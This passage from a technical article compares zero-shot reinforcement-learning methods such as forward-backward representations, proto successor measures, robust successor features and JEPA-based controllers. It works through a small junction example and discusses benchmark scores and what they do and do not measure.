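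The junction example suggests that B is not the part that contains world knowledge, even though it does not take z as an input. For rewards in the three final rooms, three dimensions are enough. We can scale B so that, after multiplication by ρ, it is (1, 0, 0) for C, (0, 1, 0) for X and (0, 0, 1) for Y. Then z is the list of rewards, and F(A,enter,z) is (0, 0.81, 0) if X has the larger reward and (0, 0, 0.81) if Y does. In this solution B does not depend on any policy, but it would also be the same if the doors led elsewhere. All the information about the doors is in F, where it is mixed with the policy.

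In a larger problem with fewer dimensions, B does reflect the world. Touati and Ollivier describe it as representing the ways to reach a state. But what fits into a small B depends on the policies and data used in training. The individual entries of B also have no fixed meaning, because, as *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* notes, rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged. An engineer should therefore check the product against the world by fixing z, running π_z and counting visits. If the tables are complete and exact, inverting them for several labels should also give the same one-step model each time, because the doors are the same for every policy.

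Compression usually prevents this second check. The same paper proves that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. With fewer dimensions, the table has no inverse, and for some rewards the error in the best values is arbitrarily large.

Compression can also remove part of the goal. Touati and Ollivier point out that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If B gives X and Y the same vector and both are equally common in the data, a reward of 10 at X and −10 at Y produces z = 0. The agent then behaves as if it had no goal, even though the engineer specified the goal correctly and the agent may have seen where both doors lead. In the three-part error split, this would count as an error in the reward, although it comes from a vector learned from transitions.

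Training is also circular, because F has to predict what π_z will do, and π_z chooses its actions using F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* shows that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason, and leaves open whether the method converges. In a test with three states and three actions, the error in FB's predicted occupancies was still about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Multiplying rewards by positive numbers and adding constants should leave the best policy and F unchanged, but this did not hold exactly for FB in the paper's tests.

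The proposed alternative, one-step FB, removes z from F and predicts occupancies only for the policy that collected the data. It then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the same small problem, all its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, but the problem it was solving was easier because its target was fixed. One-step FB is a method with a fixed reference policy, so it would stay out at the junction if the data came from an agent that chose at random.

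Neither version learns what untried actions do. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which all "left" moves were missing from the data for a maze. FB overestimated the value of the missing moves and failed to reach either of two goals after a million training steps. A variant that lowers the values of actions absent from the data reached both. The policy chooses the action with the highest predicted value, even if that action never appears in the data, and no recorded move can then correct the prediction. Varying z shows how predictions depend on the policy, but it cannot show what untried actions do.

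### A basis for all policies

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, take a different approach and look for what the occupancies of all policies have in common. Let d(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. For any policy,

Σ_a d(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a'),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The equation balances visits. The agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else. The policy does not appear in the equation, and the unknown visit counts enter only as weighted sums.

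The solutions of such a system form an affine set, the generalization of a line or plane that need not pass through zero. One can write every solution as

d = b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where the bias b is one particular solution, the basis vectors φ are the directions in which d can change without upsetting the balance, and the coefficients w say how far to go in each direction. (These w are not reward weights, and these φ are not reward features.) The equations determine b and the basis from the transitions, the discount factor and the starting point. A policy affects only the coefficients.

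For the junction agent starting in A, there are two coefficients. Let w₁ be the number of discounted visits to B in which it takes x, and w₂ the number in which it takes y. Each of these visits reduces the count for C by 1 and adds 0.9 to the count for X or Y. The occupancies of C, X and Y are therefore

(0.9, 0, 0) + w₁(−1, 0.9, 0) + w₂(−1, 0, 0.9).

| Policy | w₁ | w₂ | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
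| stay out | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| enter, then x | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| enter, then y | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| random in A and B | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

No visit count can be negative, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least 0 and add up to at most 0.9. These limits form a triangle whose corners are the first three policies in the table. With the original rewards, the total is 4.5 + 4w₁ − 5w₂, which reaches its maximum of 8.1 at "enter, then x". After the swap, the total is 4.5 − 5w₁ + 4w₂ and the best corner is "enter, then y", but the bias and basis vectors stay the same. Rerouting x to C instead changes the first basis vector to (−0.1, 0, 0), whatever the agent's goal or policy.

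This separates world knowledge from goals, as the two-factor reading was meant to, but it uses three parts instead of two. The bias and basis describe the world, the coefficients describe the policy, and the rewards describe the goal. The occupancy factor combines the world and policy parts, so it is not world knowledge by itself.

Agarwal and colleagues extend the result to tables with a row for every starting pair of state and action. The balance equation constrains each row separately, so it allows a table whose row for A assumes the agent takes x in B while its row for B assumes the agent takes y. Some tables in the set therefore describe no single policy. This doesn't matter when the agent looks for the best values, because one policy is best from every starting point.

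A one-step model is also independent of any policy, and in the exact case it contains the same information as the basis and bias. The transitions determine the basis and bias, and the earlier inversion formula recovers the transitions from any complete state-action table in the set. But with a one-step model the agent has to simulate each plan step by step, whereas every choice of coefficients for the basis already satisfies the balance equation over the whole future.

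The agent still has to choose the coefficients that give the highest total reward without making any visit count negative. In the exact case, this is the linear-programming form of planning. For one starting point, the number of coefficients is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, or 300 for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the strictest sense of "zero-shot" for methods whose computation at this stage does not grow with the number of policies they represent. Unlike a search through stored policies, FB meets this definition, because the agent computes one z and then acts.

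In large worlds, Agarwal and colleagues learn the basis with a neural network. They generate training policies from random numbers. Each number, combined with a code for the state, selects one action in that state, so every number defines a complete deterministic policy. The network learns one basis for all the policies and separate coefficients for each. Training uses no rewards, real or invented, and no maximization.

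An approximate basis depends more on the sampled policies than the exact one does, because its capacity is limited and training favors the occupancies of those policies. If reaching a distant room requires the right choice at 20 two-way forks in a row, about one random policy in a million will reach it. The basis may then represent the useful route badly, even if it represents aimless behavior well. This error would come from the choice of training policies, even though nobody trained the network for a goal. Agarwal and colleagues say that it is unclear how large the basis should be, and they leave the effect of limited data for later study.

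### Separate inputs for the dynamics

An occupancy factor can also be wrong because the world has changed. In the robust successor features of Nikulski and colleagues, transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, just as rewards are. With p as the weights for the present dynamics, the value of an action is

Q = p·τ(s,a,z,q)·w.

The learned factor τ takes two labels, z for the goal and q for the dynamics under which the policy is optimal, so an engineer can vary the rewards, the dynamics and the policy separately.

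But p applies only to the first step. After that, τ predicts what would happen under q. Suppose x and y swap destinations in the junction example, and the agent updates p but keeps the old q. In B, it correctly predicts that x now leads to Y. In A, the first step still leads to B, so the agent predicts a visit to X, as before. This is the same kind of mistake as in policy revaluation, except that the agent relies on old dynamics rather than an old choice. To correct it, the agent must also change q, and τ must be accurate for the new q.

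Nikulski and colleagues tested the method in a small grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways and received a penalty for each step. They trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty and tested on 620, giving the agents the true weights. Robust successor features chose the best action in 93.6% of states, with an average value error of 0.063. Universal successor features did so in 86.7% of states, with an average error of 0.131. Universal successor features had no input for the dynamics, so they could not adjust when the floor became more slippery. The result shows that this input helps with transfer, but not that τ is independent of the policy, since τ takes the policy's label as an input.

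A version trained with only one step cost had the largest value error, 0.263, but chose the best action in 91.3% of states. A version trained with only one level of slipperiness had a smaller value error, 0.186, but chose the best action less often, in 86.8% of states. An agent can choose well with poor predictions if the errors don't change which action has the highest predicted value, so its choices alone are weak evidence about the accuracy of its occupancy factor.

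*BeJEPA* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) combines a one-step model with an occupancy factor in a controller for humanoid robots. The one-step model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, without taking the goal as input. A second network, the occupancy factor, takes a state and a goal and predicts a weighted average of the features the robot will encounter later, with more weight on sooner ones. To evaluate an action, the controller predicts the next state with the first network and passes it to the second. An engineer can score the one-step model directly against the robot's movements, whatever the robot's goal was.

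The separation is incomplete because both networks share and train the encoder that turns states into features. Yan and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of the one-step error during training, so the long-run predictions increasingly influence the features. In 20-second motion-tracking tests on a standard collection of human movements, their controller's error in body position was 61.7% lower than that of BFM-Zero, an earlier controller that also received the robot's position and heading. But their controller also used its one-step model to adjust actions during the test, so the comparison does not measure how much the separation contributed.

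### What the benchmark scores measure

Most comparisons of these methods score an agent on new tasks after training without their rewards. The table gives average scores for three simulated bodies with four tasks each, such as walking and running. The first two columns come from Agarwal and colleagues, and the other three from *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*

| Body | FB (2024 test) | Proto successor measure (2024 test) | FB (2026 test) | One-step FB (2026 test) | TD-JEPA (2026 test) |
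|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-legged walker | 595 | 689 | 400 | 379 | 316 |
| "cheetah" | 586 | 626 | 271 | 378 | 185 |
| four-legged robot | 569 | 619 | 246 | 645 | 461 |

The method in the last column comes from *TD-JEPA* (2025). It learns one set of features to describe the present state and another to describe the future. Its predictor takes the present features, an action and a label z, and approximates the successor features of the policy for z. That policy takes the action whose prediction has the highest product with z. For a new task, the agent finds z by fitting the observed rewards to the features. The method is therefore policy-conditioned in the same way as universal successor features. Its scores in the table come from a new implementation written for the 2026 test.

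FB's score for the four-legged robot in the 2024 test is more than twice its score in the 2026 test. For every body, FB's score differs more between the two tests than it does from the proto successor measure's score, so details of implementation and data may matter as much as the choice of method. The 2026 paper gives inconsistent earlier results as its reason for reimplementing all the methods and using the same settings wherever possible. In the 2026 test, one-step FB scored higher than FB in eight of ten domains, although several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

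The advantage of the proto successor measure is also uneven. For the walker, most of the advantage came from the flip task, where the proto successor measure scored 641 and FB scored 206. FB was better at running. On the four-legged robot, features based on a random walk, combined with policies trained for many invented rewards, scored 601, close to the proto successor measure's 619. For these three bodies, Agarwal and colleagues also split their basis into two factors, one of which supplied reward features, so the scores partly measure how useful those features are.

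All these scores measure transfer, and a method can score well even if its occupancy factor covers few policies. One-step FB predicts visits for only one policy, yet it usually beat FB, which is meant to predict visits for all of them. The benchmarks do not test whether the factor is independent of policy. One could test this by training the same method twice in the same world, with different ranges of goals or different exploration policies, and comparing what the two copies learned about the transitions. A policy-free factor should be the same both times, apart from rotations and other changes that do not affect the predictions.

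In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer by examining the two factors separately. They studied why methods of this kind do much worse when the agent sees images instead of exact positions and speeds. On a task where the walker had to stand, they compared predicted rewards and predicted values with the total reward of recorded movements. Predicted rewards rose with the actual totals whether or not the agent saw images. Predicted values followed the totals closely when the agent had exact information, but only weakly when it saw images. They conclude that the images mainly harmed the occupancy factor.

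To remedy this, they trained the part of the network that processes images on one-step dynamics. It learned to predict the next state from an action, and the action from two successive states. Predicted values then followed the totals closely again, so the occupancy factor had been missing information that one-step prediction could supply. However, the agents also differed in how well they had learned to act. A weak link between predicted and actual totals can mean that an agent predicts badly, or that it correctly predicts the results of a poor policy. Running each agent's own policy and counting its visits would distinguish these cases.
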